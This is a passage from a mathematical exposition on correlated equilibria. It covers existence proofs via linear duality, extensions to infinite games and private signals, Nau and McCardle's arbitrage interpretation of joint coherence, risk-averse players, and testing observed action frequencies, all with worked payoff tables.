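Let a be an action with the largest v(a). No bracket is positive for this a, so the sum can't be positive. This contradiction proves that a stationary distribution exists.

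Farkas's alternative again only restates the question, and a separate observation about the largest entry answers it. *Properties and applications of dual reduction* (2008) notes that Hart and Schmeidler derived the equivalent lemma from the minimax theorem, so the existence of stationary distributions for finite Markov chains is also a consequence of linear duality. The whole proof therefore needs no fixed-point theorem of the kind Nash used.

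Nau and McCardle point out that a stationary distribution is also a fixed point, but of a linear map from probability distributions to probability distributions. Proofs of Nash's theorem usually rely on the much stronger fact that every continuous map of a suitable set into itself has a fixed point.

### How the two proofs differ

Hart and Schmeidler's proof replaces the system of inequalities with a zero-sum game. As Stein (2010) describes it in *A partial proof of Nash's Theorem via exchangeable equilibria*, the maximizer chooses an action profile for all the original players, and the minimizer chooses one of those players and a pair of that player's actions (a, b). If the profile assigns a to that player, the maximizer receives the player's loss from switching to b. Otherwise the payoff is zero.

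For matching pennies, the payoff matrix of this auxiliary game is the table of losses above, without the multipliers and W. A mixed strategy for the maximizer is a distribution q over action profiles, and it guarantees a payoff of at least zero exactly when q is a correlated equilibrium. The minimizer can always make the payoff zero by choosing a pair with a = b. So the original game has a correlated equilibrium exactly when the auxiliary game has value zero.

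By the minimax theorem, it is enough to show that for each of the minimizer's mixed strategies, the maximizer has a reply with a payoff of at least zero. Each mixed strategy is a set of multipliers scaled to add up to 1, and the product of the stationary distributions is such a reply.

Hart and Schmeidler also find each stationary distribution through a game. For row's multipliers of 2 and 1, it has these payoffs:

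| | T | B |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2 | −2 |
| **B** | −1 | 1 |

Each diagonal entry is the sum of the multipliers out of its row's action, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the multiplier from the row's action to the column's. If the row chooser uses the distribution x, the expected payoff in each column is that action's outflow minus its inflow. Each row sums to zero, so the column payoffs also sum to zero. A strategy that guarantees at least zero must therefore give exactly zero in every column, which makes it stationary. Here, this strategy puts probability 1/3 on T, as before.

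For each action profile, Nau and McCardle's proof uses a version of Farkas's alternative to check whether some correlated equilibrium gives that profile positive probability. If none does, some multipliers make W negative at that profile and not positive at any other. If this were true of every profile, adding up all these multipliers would make W negative everywhere, which the Markov-chain step rules out. Nau and McCardle interpret the multipliers as the stakes in an outsider's bets with the players, which the next section discusses.

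This proof establishes existence and also identifies which profiles can occur. Hart and Schmeidler's proof is a shorter way to show existence alone. Nau and McCardle had finished their first draft in December 1987 when they learned of Hart and Schmeidler's proof, which they describe as "somewhat earlier". They noticed that both proofs introduce an outsider who plays against all the players together, use linear duality, and need a similar technical lemma.

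### Why the product distribution need not be an equilibrium

The Markov-chain step produces a distribution in which the players act independently. If it were also a correlated equilibrium, it would be a Nash equilibrium, and we would have an easy proof of Nash's theorem. But the step handles only one set of multipliers at a time, and the stationary distributions change with the multipliers.

In the example above, row plays T with probability 1/3 and column plays L with probability 3/4. Row should switch from B to T, because column plays L most of the time. The incentive inequality for that switch fails:

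2q(BR) − 2q(BL) = 2/6 − 1 = −2/3.

The inequality for the opposite switch, from T to B, holds with 2q(TL) − 2q(TR) = 1/3 to spare. The two amounts cancel when weighted by 1 and 2. Stationarity guarantees that they cancel, but not that each inequality holds.

A critic who saw this distribution would put all the weight on row's switch from B to T. Under these new multipliers, row's stationary distribution puts all its probability on T. If column still mostly plays L, the critic would then put weight on column's switch from L to R, and column's stationary distribution would change too.

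Matching pennies does have one distribution that answers every critic. The incentive inequalities reduce to

q(TL) ≥ q(TR) ≥ q(BR) ≥ q(BL) ≥ q(TL),

so all four probabilities equal 1/4. Under this distribution W averages zero for all multipliers, because each column of the table of losses adds up to zero. In general, though, looking for a product distribution that works against all multipliers at once means looking for a Nash equilibrium.

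The difference is that the players choose after the critic in the Markov-chain step. By the minimax theorem, they can do equally well by choosing first, but only if they can mix their possible replies. A mixture of product distributions can be any distribution, including the fair coin toss between TL and BM in the first section's example. Stein points to the same pattern in matching pennies. Whatever mixed strategy row's opponent uses, row has a single action that averages at least zero against it, but row must mix its two actions to guarantee that average against every strategy.

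The dependence on the multipliers is easiest to see for *coarse* correlated equilibria. There, a player must decide whether to deviate before hearing the recommendation, and a player who deviates plays one fixed action. Each player therefore has only one multiplier per action. *Computation of exact equilibria* (Farina, 2024) adapts Hart and Schmeidler's proof to this case. Each player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the actions' multipliers, so no Markov chain is needed. A player with multipliers of 1, 2 and 3 plays the three actions with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

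Restricting the replies can strengthen the conclusion. In a symmetric two-player game, we can assume the critic treats both players alike, so they can share a stationary distribution. Minimax then yields a correlated equilibrium that is a mixture of distributions in which both players independently use the same strategy. Stein calls this an exchangeable equilibrium. Not every symmetric correlated equilibrium has this form. In the game of chicken from the first section, the mediator chose three profiles with probability 1/3 each and never chose (bottom, right). If both players independently used the same strategy, and it gave bottom (right for the column player) positive probability, they would sometimes play (bottom, right). A mixture of such distributions that avoids (bottom, right) must therefore put all its probability on (top, left).

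Stein and two coauthors tried to extend this idea into a new proof of Nash's theorem by imposing more and more symmetry. Sergiu Hart and Eran Shmaya found an error in the extension. Stein acknowledges the error and leaves it unresolved.

### Games with infinitely many actions

Both steps of the proof rely on finiteness. Suppose a single player picks a positive whole number n and receives 1 − 1/n. No distribution over these numbers is an equilibrium, because replacing each n with n + 1 always increases the payoff. Multipliers of 1 on all these switches make W negative at every n. The Markov-chain step can't rule out these multipliers, because a chain that always moves from n to n + 1 has no stationary distribution. The chain never moves into 1, so 1 must have probability zero. It moves into 2 only from 1, so 2 must also have probability zero, and so on for every n.

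If the player can also choose "infinity" and receive 1, that choice is an equilibrium. Hart and Schmeidler's extension relies on conditions that rule out such gaps. According to Stein and colleagues, payoffs must vary continuously with the actions, and each player's set of actions must be a compact Hausdorff space, a class that includes closed intervals such as [0, 1] and all finite sets.

If a mediator draws recommendations from a continuous distribution, each particular recommendation has probability zero. An incentive inequality for a single recommendation would then reduce to 0 ≥ 0, so every continuous distribution would satisfy it. The standard definition of a correlated equilibrium therefore uses departure functions, each of which assigns a replacement ζ(a) to every recommendation a. A distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains on average from any such function. The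 functions must be measurable so that these averages are well defined. In a finite game, this definition is equivalent to the usual one, which has a separate inequality for each recommendation.

Stein outlines how the existence proof proceeds:

1. Replace each set of actions with a finite grid.
2. Apply the finite theorem to the resulting game.
3. Show that its equilibrium is nearly an equilibrium of the original game.
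4. Make the grid finer and show that the limit is an exact equilibrium.

The last step is trivial for Nash equilibria but difficult for correlated ones, because a small change in the recommendations can greatly change what they reveal. Stein illustrates this with a symmetric game in which row's payoffs are

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **b** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 2 |

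Suppose the mediator chooses aa, ac, ca and cc with probability 1/4 each. A player who hears a gets 1 by obeying and would average (0 + 2)/2 = 1 by switching to c. A player who hears c also averages 1 and can't gain by switching, so this is a correlated equilibrium. If the mediator instead uses bc in place of ac and cb in place of ca, the payoffs at these profiles stay the same, because a and b are interchangeable. But a player who hears b now knows that the other heard c, and can get 2 instead of 1 by switching to c.

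In a game with a continuum of actions, a and b could be as close together as we like, so distributions arbitrarily near an equilibrium may still let a player gain a lot by deviating. The existence proof needs only the opposite direction, that a limit of ever better approximate equilibria is an equilibrium, which is true but takes delicate measure theory to prove.

*Learning correlated equilibria in games with compact sets of strategies* (Stoltz and Lugosi, 2005) studies the same definition through repeated play. If the strategy sets are convex and compact and every player uses a suitable regret-minimizing method, the observed frequencies of play converge to the set of correlated equilibria. According to Stein and colleagues, each player has to solve a fixed-point equation in every round, which may be hard in general.

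### Games with infinitely many players

Hart and Schmeidler also cover some infinite games that have no Nash equilibria. *Symmetry, equilibria, and approximate equilibria in games with countably many players* (Rachmilevitch, 2013) discusses a game by Bezalel Peleg that shows how correlation can help. Players 1, 2, 3 and so on each choose 0 or 1. A player who chooses 0 gets 0. A player who chooses 1 gets 1 if finitely many players choose 1, and −1 if infinitely many do.

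If the players randomize independently, the probability that finitely many choose 1 is either zero or one, by Kolmogorov's zero-one law. If the probability is one, everyone should choose 1, but then infinitely many do. If it is zero, everyone should choose 0, but then nobody chooses 1. So the game has no equilibrium in which the players randomize independently.

A mediator can avoid this all-or-nothing choice by tossing a fair coin. On heads, the mediator draws a positive whole number K, which is at least i with probability 1/i for each i, and tells players 1 to K to choose 1. On tails, the mediator tells each player i to choose 1 with probability 1/i, independently of the others. Finitely many players are told to choose 1 on heads, but infinitely many are on tails, with probability one, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. Player i is told to choose 1 with the same probability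 in both cases, so player i learns nothing about the coin from the recommendation. Choosing 1 therefore has an expected payoff of 0, the same as choosing 0, and every player is willing to obey.

Some infinite games have no correlated equilibrium. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) studies models of very large populations in which no single player affects the overall distribution of play. It gives one such game with no correlated equilibrium, or even a coarse one, and another with correlated equilibria but no Nash equilibria. Continuity conditions that guarantee Nash equilibria also guarantee correlated ones. But the paper lists a mean-field version of Hart and Schmeidler's proof as an open problem, partly because their argument relies on a single player's change having an effect.

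### Private signals and Stinchcombe's correction

Limits cause another difficulty when players receive private information before they act. *Correlated equilibrium existence for infinite games with type-dependent strategies* (Stinchcombe, 2011) studies games with finitely many players whose payoffs depend continuously on their actions and may also depend on their private signals, such as competition between firms with private cost estimates. These games need not have Nash equilibria, so a proof that a correlated equilibrium exists can't start from a Nash equilibrium.

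Kevin Cotter published an existence argument in 1991. It approximates the game by letting players use only finitely many categories of signals, then makes the categories finer. Cotter used *finitely additive* probabilities to obtain a limit of the resulting equilibria. These add up correctly over finitely many separate events but not necessarily over infinitely many. For example, such a probability can assign zero to every whole number and one to the set of all whole numbers. Cotter then replaced the limit with a nearby ordinary probability, but Stinchcombe found that this replacement can fail.

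In Stinchcombe's counterexample, two players both see the same random number between 0 and 1 and then choose L or R. Each gets 10 if both choose L, 2 if both choose R, and 0 if they differ. If the players divide the interval into 2ⁿ equal pieces and both choose L and R on alternate pieces, their choices always match. This is therefore an equilibrium, and each player's average payoff is (10 + 2)/2 = 6.

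As n grows, the pieces become so fine that each player's strategy, viewed separately, approaches "choose L with probability 1/2 whatever the number". If both players follow these limiting strategies independently, they match only half the time and average (10 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 3. They are no longer in equilibrium, because either player could get 5 by always choosing L. Cotter's limit argument would make this pair of strategies the mediator's only recommendation. That would not be a correlated equilibrium, because a correlated equilibrium that always recommends the same strategies must be a Nash equilibrium.

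In this example, a public coin toss restores the coordination and the average payoff of 6. It is difficult to do this in every game without giving players information about one another's private signals. Finitely additive probabilities can preserve the coordination, but Stinchcombe considers them hard to interpret as devices that players could use. Researchers still study them, and *There Ain't No Such Thing as a Free Equilibrium* (2026) credits Khan and colleagues with using them to prove that equilibria exist universally.

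Stinchcombe's own proof uses nonstandard analysis, which adds infinitely small and infinitely large numbers to the real numbers. It divides the signals into infinitely small pieces, and each player observes both the original signal and the piece that contains it. The pieces preserve the alternating pattern that ordinary limits lose. The hardest part is to show that a player's piece reveals nothing about the other players' signals beyond what the original signal reveals. The expanded game has a Nash equilibrium, and Stinchcombe shows that this equilibrium has the same outcomes as a correlated equilibrium of the original game.

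## Which action profiles can occur in a correlated equilibrium

Every finite game has a correlated equilibrium, but a particular action profile may have probability zero in all of them. We can test a profile d by adding the strict condition q(d) > 0 to the incentive inequalities. Farkas's alternative then gives either an equilibrium in which d occurs or a list of multipliers that rules d out. Nau and McCardle interpret these multipliers as an outsider's bets with the players, and argue that rational players would avoid any profile that lets the outsider profit without risk.

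### Adding one strict condition

Let D be the matrix from the previous section, with one row for each incentive inequality and one column for each profile. Profile d can occur exactly when this system is feasible:

Dq ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, q(d) > 0.

As in the earlier question about TM, rescaling lets us replace q(d) > 0 with q(d) ≥ 1. Write the inequalities as −Dq ≤ 0 and −q(d) ≤ −1, with multipliers y ≥ 0 and t ≥ 0. By the mixed form of Farkas's alternative, the system is infeasible exactly when some y and t satisfy

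−yD − t·e_d ≥ 0 and −t < 0,

where e_d has a 1 in position d and zeros elsewhere. The entries of yD are the numbers W(s) from the existence proof, so this means

W(d) < 0, and W(s) ≤ 0 for every other profile s.

The existence proof showed that no multipliers make W negative at every profile. However, multipliers can often make W negative at a given profile d and at most zero elsewhere. Nau and McCardle call d *jointly coherent* if no multipliers do this. They prove that a profile has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium exactly when it is jointly coherent.

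If one list of multipliers rules out profile d and another rules out d′, their sum rules out both. So there is a single list that rules out every profile that can't occur. Similarly, an average of correlated equilibria is a correlated equilibrium, so a single equilibrium can give positive probability to every profile that can occur.

Joint coherence is a property of whole profiles, not of separate actions. Suppose both players get 1 at TL and 0 everywhere else:

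| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

TL and BR are both Nash equilibria, so each of the four actions can occur in a correlated equilibrium, even weakly dominated ones such as B. But the profiles BL and TR cannot occur. The incentive inequality for row's switch from B to T is −q(BL) ≥ 0, so q(BL) must be zero, and the inequality for column's switch from R to L likewise requires q(TR) to be zero.

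### The bets behind the multipliers

A player who chooses action j when k was available must expect j to pay at least as much as k. The player should therefore accept a small bet that pays

uᵢ(j, s) − uᵢ(k, s)

if the player chooses j and the others play s, and pays nothing if the player chooses another action. An outside observer decides how much of each such bet to buy. Nau and McCardle imagine that she puts her stakes in sealed envelopes, one for each action of each player. After choosing their actions, the players open the matching envelopes and settle the bets.

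If the observer's stakes are the multipliers y, the players together receive W(s) from her, so she gains −W(s). Multipliers that rule out d therefore give her a combination of bets on which she never loses and on which she wins if the players choose d. This standard is weaker than the one in the betting theorem for a single bookmaker, where the bettor had to gain in every state. Nau and McCardle hold the players responsible for the outcome, not for accepting the bets, because the players control which profile occurs.

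*Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games* (Nau, 2011) explains why each bet is conditional on the player's own action. An unconditional bet on the opponents' actions could reveal too much about the player's beliefs, and nobody would want to take the other side of a bet on an action the player controls. A conditional bet reveals only what the player would have to believe to prefer one action to another.

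These bets leave out how a player's payoff depends on what the others do. For example, adding 100 to both of row's payoffs in the L column would make row much keener for column to play L, but it wouldn't change the bets or the set of correlated equilibria.

### Relying on another player's mistake

In Nau and McCardle's first example, T strictly dominates B:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
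| **B** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

R is better than L for column only if row plays B. The observer puts a stake of 2 on row's switch from B to T and a stake of 1 on column's switch from R to L. Her gains are:

| Profile | From row | From column | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TR | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| BL | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| BR | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Only TL can occur in a correlated equilibrium. At BR, column has guessed correctly that row would make a mistake, so the observer has to pay 1 to column. She still gains 1 overall, because row's mistake earns her 2. If both stakes were 1, she would only break even at BR, and the bets would not rule it out.

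The same method works for any number of rounds of elimination. Suppose an action becomes strictly dominated only after we have removed some others. Bets against that action can lose money only at profiles containing an action we removed earlier, and large enough stakes on the earlier removals cover the loss. A jointly coherent profile therefore contains only rationalizable actions, as long as players may believe that their opponents' actions are correlated.

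### Trying to outguess the other player

The converse is false. Nau and McCardle take the following game from Douglas Bernheim's work on rationalizability:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **M** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **B** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Every action is rationalizable. Row would play T expecting R, column would play R expecting B, row would play B expecting L, and column would play L expecting T. M and C are best replies to each other.

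Suppose the observer puts a stake of 1 on each switch to the middle action, from T or B to M and from L or R to C. At TL, row gets 0 instead of the 5 that M would have paid, so the observer wins 5 from row. Column gets 7 instead of 5, so she pays column 2 and keeps 3. Her total gains are:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **M** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **B** | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Only MC can occur in a correlated equilibrium, and it is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. Nau and McCardle also put stakes on the switches between T and B and between L and R, but these stakes cancel at every profile.

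At each corner of the table, one player has outguessed the other. The winner gets 2 more than the middle action would have given, and the loser gets 5 less. If the players shared a single probability distribution over the profiles, their average gains from guessing would add up to less than zero, so at least one would do better by playing the middle action. These profiles are rationalizable because, under rationalizability, both players can expect to win the guessing contest.

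### Profiles that no Nash equilibrium contains

Joint coherence can also allow more than Nash equilibrium does. Aumann supplied Nau and McCardle with this example, based on work by Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | 10, 5 | 5, 10 | 6, 6 |
| **B** | 5, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 5 | 6, 6 |
| **C** | 10, 5 | 5, 10 | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |
| **D** | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 7, 7 |

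The only Nash equilibrium is Dd, where each player gets 7. Suppose a mediator rolls a die to choose among Ab, Ac, Ba, Bc, Ca and Cb. A row player who hears A knows that the column player is equally likely to have heard b or c. Obeying yields 7.5 on average, compared with 5 for B, 2.5 for C and 6 for D. The same reasoning applies to the other recommendations, so this is a correlated equilibrium, and both players prefer it to Dd.

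All sixteen profiles are jointly coherent. Suppose the mediator tosses a fair coin. On heads, the mediator rolls the die as before, and on tails, chooses each of the sixteen profiles with equal probability. Each of the six original profiles then has probability 11/96, and each of the other ten has probability 3/96. After hearing A, row averages 183/28 by obeying and 171/28 by switching to D, the best alternative. After hearing D, row averages 25/4 by obeying and 21/4 by switching. The same calculations show that obeying is also best for row's remaining actions and for column.

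With three players, joint coherence can allow actions that aren't even rationalizable if players must believe that their opponents act independently. In another of Nau and McCardle's examples, row picks T or B, column picks L or R, and a third player picks l, c or r. If the third player picks c, everyone gets 2 at TL and BR and 0 otherwise. Given the payoffs from l and r, c is optimal only if TL and BR each have a probability of at least 1/3. Row and column can't produce these probabilities by choosing independently, and in every Nash equilibrium each player gets 1. But the third player could announce a plan to play c and ask the others to settle privately on TL or BR. Nobody has to specify exact probabilities, as long as the third player has no reason to think that either profile has a probability below 1/3.

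Nau and McCardle therefore share Aumann's puzzlement that game theorists treat Nash equilibrium as the fundamental concept. Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, argues that correlated equilibrium is more fundamental. One objection is that players often have no mediator or shared signal. Nau and McCardle reply that players need some communication to know the game and one another's rationality, and that this usually gives them a chance to coordinate.

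Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, add that correlation may exist only from the observer's point of view, because the players may have settled on one of several Nash equilibria without the observer knowing which. This can't justify a profile such as Ab in the 4×4 game, where Dd is the only Nash equilibrium. Justifying Ab requires actual correlation, or at least players who consider it possible.

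### Is the common prior a theorem?

In his 1987 argument, Aumann assumes that the players start with the same beliefs. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, considers Aumann's defense of this assumption purely formal and finds it hard to give the assumption a substantive meaning.

Nau and McCardle assume that the players accept the bets implied by their choices, and that the group doesn't give an outsider a riskless profit. They don't assume shared beliefs, and instead derive the shared probability distribution from Farkas's alternative. The players don't need to know this distribution, or even have precise beliefs, but they act as if they had agreed on some correlated equilibrium.

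A second theorem applies the same reasoning to Aumann's setting. Suppose the players plan to base their actions on outside events, such as the weather, which each may observe only in part, and that they accept bets conditional on what they observe. Their plan then avoids a sure loss to the observer exactly when a single probability distribution over the events makes every player's part of the plan optimal. Under that distribution, their actions form a correlated equilibrium.

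The argument here relies heavily on the assumption that the group avoids arbitrage. In Bernheim's game, suppose row is certain that column will play R, and column is certain that row will play T. Row plays T and column plays L. Each expects to win 2 from the observer, and neither has chosen badly given their own beliefs. Column wins 2 and row loses 5, so the observer wins 3, but only because the players disagree. Column has no obvious reason to mind row's loss.

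Nau and McCardle distinguish three standards. The first requires each player to avoid individual arbitrage, and the second makes that requirement common knowledge. Together these lead only to rationalizability. The third, which they call an "inductive extrapolation" of the second, forbids all arbitrage against the group and leads to correlated equilibrium. Given the bets, the third standard holds exactly when a shared distribution exists, so someone who doubts the common prior can reasonably doubt this standard too.

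They argue for it by analogy with markets, where a trader can profit from two people who quote different odds. In the 1991 paper, they suggest that competition from such traders gradually favors people whose behavior gives traders no riskless profit. This argument is more convincing for an active market than for a single game between strangers.

Their approach does require less precise beliefs. If the players also had to post exact odds on one another's actions, they would have to agree on a particular equilibrium, even where the choice of equilibrium did not affect their actions. Each player's odds would also have to depend on that player's own action. Nau and McCardle note that requiring the same odds whatever the player does would amount to assuming Nash equilibrium.

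### Would players accept the bets?

Border himself was skeptical of arguments that treat betting odds as beliefs. Border and Segal (1994), in *Dutch Books and Conditional Probability*, point out that a bookmaker sets odds strategically, in a game against bettors. In equilibrium, the bookmaker might not update the odds according to the rules of conditional probability, even though failing to do so allows a Dutch book. *Coherent Odds and Subjective Probability*, also by Border and Segal, concludes that when people behave strategically, their betting rates are prices at which they will trade, not their subjective probabilities. Similarly, a player might refuse the observer's bets, or offer misleading ones, to hide information from opponents.

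Nau treats the bets as one way to make the players' payoffs common knowledge, and doesn't claim that players must bet. If everyone already knows the payoffs, as game theorists usually assume, then everyone knows which bets would be acceptable. Modeling the decision to bet as a larger game would only raise the question of how the players came to know the rules of that game.

Nau and McCardle make a similar reply to the objection that such a betting market usually doesn't exist. They doubt that players have precise common knowledge of one another's payoffs and probabilities if those players can't even imagine how they would behave in the market. Nau admits that the results are "very stylized", since people outside casinos and financial markets seldom communicate through bets.

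These replies answer a critic who already assumes that payoffs are commonly known, but they don't show that a player with something to hide should reveal it. The theorem doesn't depend on this dispute, because the multipliers prove that a profile can't occur in a correlated equilibrium whether or not anyone bets. The betting story matters only for the further claim that rational players would avoid such a profile.

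The bets might also change the game by altering the players' payoffs. Only the sign of W matters, so the observer can make all her stakes as small as she likes. If a player strictly prefers one action, sufficiently small stakes won't change that preference, although they can break a tie.

### Risk-averse players

The argument so far assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a player at every profile, but a risk-averse player values it more after a loss than after a win. In Nau's example, two players play matching pennies for $1, with a utility function that makes an extra dollar worth twice as much to the loser as to the winner.

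Consider row's bet on T over B, which wins at TL and loses at TR. The difference in utility between the two actions is equally large at both profiles. At TR, however, row has lost the game and money is worth twice as much, so half as many dollars make up the same utility. Row will accept a bet that wins 1 at TL and loses only 1/2 at TR. Applying this to all four bets gives

π(TL) ≥ ½π(TR), π(TR) ≥ ½π(BR), π(BR) ≥ ½π(BL), π(BL) ≥ ½π(TL).

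Without the halves, all four probabilities would have to equal 1/4. With them, the solutions, which Nau calls *risk-neutral equilibria*, form a region. One corner of this region gives TL, TR, BL and BR the probabilities 2/15, 4/15, 1/15 and 8/15.

These numbers are not the players' beliefs. If a player believes that profile s has probability p(s), and an extra dollar there is worth U′(s), then a small bet with payoffs x(s) is acceptable when

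Σ p(s)U′(s)x(s) ≥ 0.

Dividing the products p(s)U′(s) by their sum gives the player's *risk-neutral probabilities*, a term from finance. A risk-neutral person who believed these probabilities would accept the same small bets as the player.

We can recover the beliefs by dividing the risk-neutral probabilities by U′(s) and rescaling:

| | TL | TR | BL | BR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk-neutral probabilities** | 2/15 | 4/15 | 1/15 | 8/15 |
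| **Row's beliefs** | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| **Column's beliefs** | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Row wins at TL and BR, so row expects to win 80 percent of the time, while column expects row to win only half the time. Aumann objected that equilibria with such different beliefs involve a "conceptual inconsistency between the players". Nau replies that an observer of risk-averse players usually can't separate their beliefs from the value they place on money, as in financial markets. *Arbitrage-Free Equilibria of Noncooperative Games* therefore applies the common prior assumption to risk-neutral probabilities instead of true ones. For risk-averse players, the absence of arbitrage implies common betting odds but not the common beliefs that Aumann assumed.

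Nau also proves that every correlated equilibrium of a game with risk-neutral players is a risk-neutral equilibrium of the same game with risk-averse players. Suppose the chosen action pays y dollars at some profile and the alternative pays z. The graph of a risk-averse player's utility function U lies below its tangents, so

(U(y) − U(z)) / U′(y) ≥ y − z.

The left side is the payoff of the risk-averse player's bet, and the right side is the payoff of the risk-neutral player's bet. Each incentive inequality is at least as easy to satisfy as before, so risk aversion can add profiles to the jointly coherent set but can't remove any.

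The observer's profit is no longer riskless, because a bet of any positive size is slightly worse for a risk-averse player than this calculation implies. She may have to pay the players a little extra to accept the bets, but this payment becomes negligible compared with her possible winnings as the stakes shrink.

Risk aversion also gives the players a reason to bet with each other, which can change the game substantially. If both players in the example toss fair coins, each has an expected utility of about −0.06, while not playing gives 0. They can agree that the winner will pay the loser $1. This side bet cancels every payoff, so each player gets 0 however they play.

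### Private information and uncertain payoffs

John Harsanyi modeled private information by giving each player a type, which determines the player's payoffs and information, and assuming that all players share a prior distribution over the types. A Bayesian equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game.

*Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* (Nau, 1992) extends the betting argument to these games. The players reveal their probabilities and payoffs by accepting gambles, and the common prior again follows from the absence of arbitrage. The result is a correlated version of Bayesian equilibrium, because the argument does not force the players' actions to be independent. If the players can also report their private information to a mediator before they act, the same approach leads to *communication equilibrium*, in which the mediator can use the reports to recommend actions.

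A player may also know only a range for each of their own payoffs. Nau then calculates the bet on j over k from the highest possible payoff of j and the lowest possible payoff of k. The player can justify j if it would be the better action under some payoffs in those ranges. This makes the incentive inequalities easier to satisfy, so more profiles may be jointly coherent.

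## Which observed action frequencies fit an equilibrium

Chambers and colleagues ask when some correlated equilibrium could have produced the marginal action frequencies that an analyst observes in a game with known payoffs. Farkas's alternative gives the condition, and its multipliers describe an outsider who charges the players fees.

### Fees and recommended switches

Let pᵢ(aᵢ) be the observed frequency of player i's action aᵢ. The unknowns are the probabilities q(a) of the action profiles. They must satisfy these conditions:

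| Condition | One for each | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| The profiles containing aᵢ have total probability pᵢ(aᵢ) | action of each player | −fᵢ(aᵢ), of either sign |
| A player who hears aᵢ doesn't gain on average by playing b | pair of actions of each player | ηᵢ(aᵢ, b) ≥ 0 |
| q(a) ≥ 0 | profile | none |

We don't need to require that the probabilities sum to 1, because each player's frequencies already do. The minus sign in front of f just makes the result easier to read.

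By the mixed form of Farkas's alternative, the system is infeasible exactly when some f and η meet two requirements. The unknown q(a) gives an inequality for every profile a:

Σᵢ fᵢ(aᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ Σ_b ηᵢ(aᵢ, b) · [uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)].

The right-hand sides of the original conditions give one strict inequality, where the inner sum runs over player i's actions:

Σᵢ Σ fᵢ(aᵢ)pᵢ(aᵢ) > 0.

Suppose an outsider signs a separate contract with each player. A player who was going to play aᵢ pays the fee fᵢ(aᵢ) and switches to b with probability ηᵢ(aᵢ, b). If the fee is negative, the outsider pays the player. The term in brackets is the player's gain from switching while the others don't switch. The upper inequality means total fees never exceed the players' total gains, whatever profile they were going to play. The lower inequality means the outsider earns money on average. According to the theorem, marginals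 fit a correlated equilibrium exactly when no such contracts exist.

Each fee depends on only one player's action, so the outsider's average income depends only on the marginals. One certificate therefore rules out infinitely many joint distributions with those marginals. If any of them were a correlated equilibrium, no switch would have a positive average gain, and the outsider's average income couldn't be positive.

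Farkas's alternative allows η to be any size, but the probabilities of switching away from an action can't add up to more than 1. Chambers and colleagues therefore multiply all the fees and all the η by the same positive number, small enough that the probabilities of switching away from each action add up to at most 1. This multiplies both sides of every inequality by the same factor, so the inequalities still hold. They assign the remaining probability to keeping the same action, which has a gain of zero.

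Rescaling each action's multipliers separately to add up to 1 would be a mistake, because it can change the ratio between different actions' multipliers. In Nau and McCardle's first example, stakes of 2 on row's switch and 1 on column's ruled out a profile that equal stakes did not. Halving both stakes, to 1 and 1/2, preserves their ratio. Row then always switches, while column switches half the time.

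Matching pennies gives an example of such a scheme. Suppose the row player plays T 60 percent of the time, and the column player plays L and R equally often. The outsider charges the row player 1 for T and pays the row player 1 for B. The row player must switch to the other action with probability 1/2, and the column player must replace L with R.

| Intended profile | Fees | Row's gain | Column's gain | Total gain |
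|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| TR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BL | −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| BR | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The fees equal the total gain in every line, and the outsider earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round. These frequencies therefore fit no correlated equilibrium.

Each player's behavior is easy to explain separately. If TL, TR, BL and BR have probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, row's choices are optimal. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, column's choices are optimal. Both distributions have the observed marginals, but no single distribution with these marginals makes both players' choices optimal.

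### The range in the running game

In the game with actions T, B, L and M, suppose row plays T half the time and column plays M with frequency m. Write t for q(TL). The marginals determine the other three probabilities:

q(TM) = 1/2 − t, q(BL) = 1 − m − t, q(BM) = m − 1/2 + t.

Both players want to match, so a larger t makes all four incentive inequalities easier to satisfy. We can therefore set t to the largest value that leaves no probability negative, which is the smaller of 1/2 and 1 − m.

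If m is at least 1/2, this gives t = 1 − m. BL then has probability 0, TM has probability m − 1/2, and BM has probability 1/2. Column's inequality for M becomes 1/2 ≥ 9(m − 1/2), or m ≤ 5/9. If m is at most 1/2, then t = 1/2 and TM has probability 0. Row's inequality for B becomes m ≥ 9(1/2 − m), or m ≥ 9/20. The other inequalities hold whenever 9/20 ≤ m ≤ 5/9, so the frequencies fit a correlated equilibrium exactly when m is in that range.

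When m is above 5/9, the outsider charges the column player 9 for M, pays the row player 10 for B, and tells the column player to replace M with L.

| Intended profile | Fees | Column's gain |
|---|---|---|
| TL | 0 | 0 |
| TM | 9 | 9 |
| BL | −10 | 0 |
| BM | −1 | −1 |

The average income is 9m − 10/2 = 9m − 5, which is positive exactly when m exceeds 5/9. In the case left open in the first section, m = 3/4 and the average income is 7/4.

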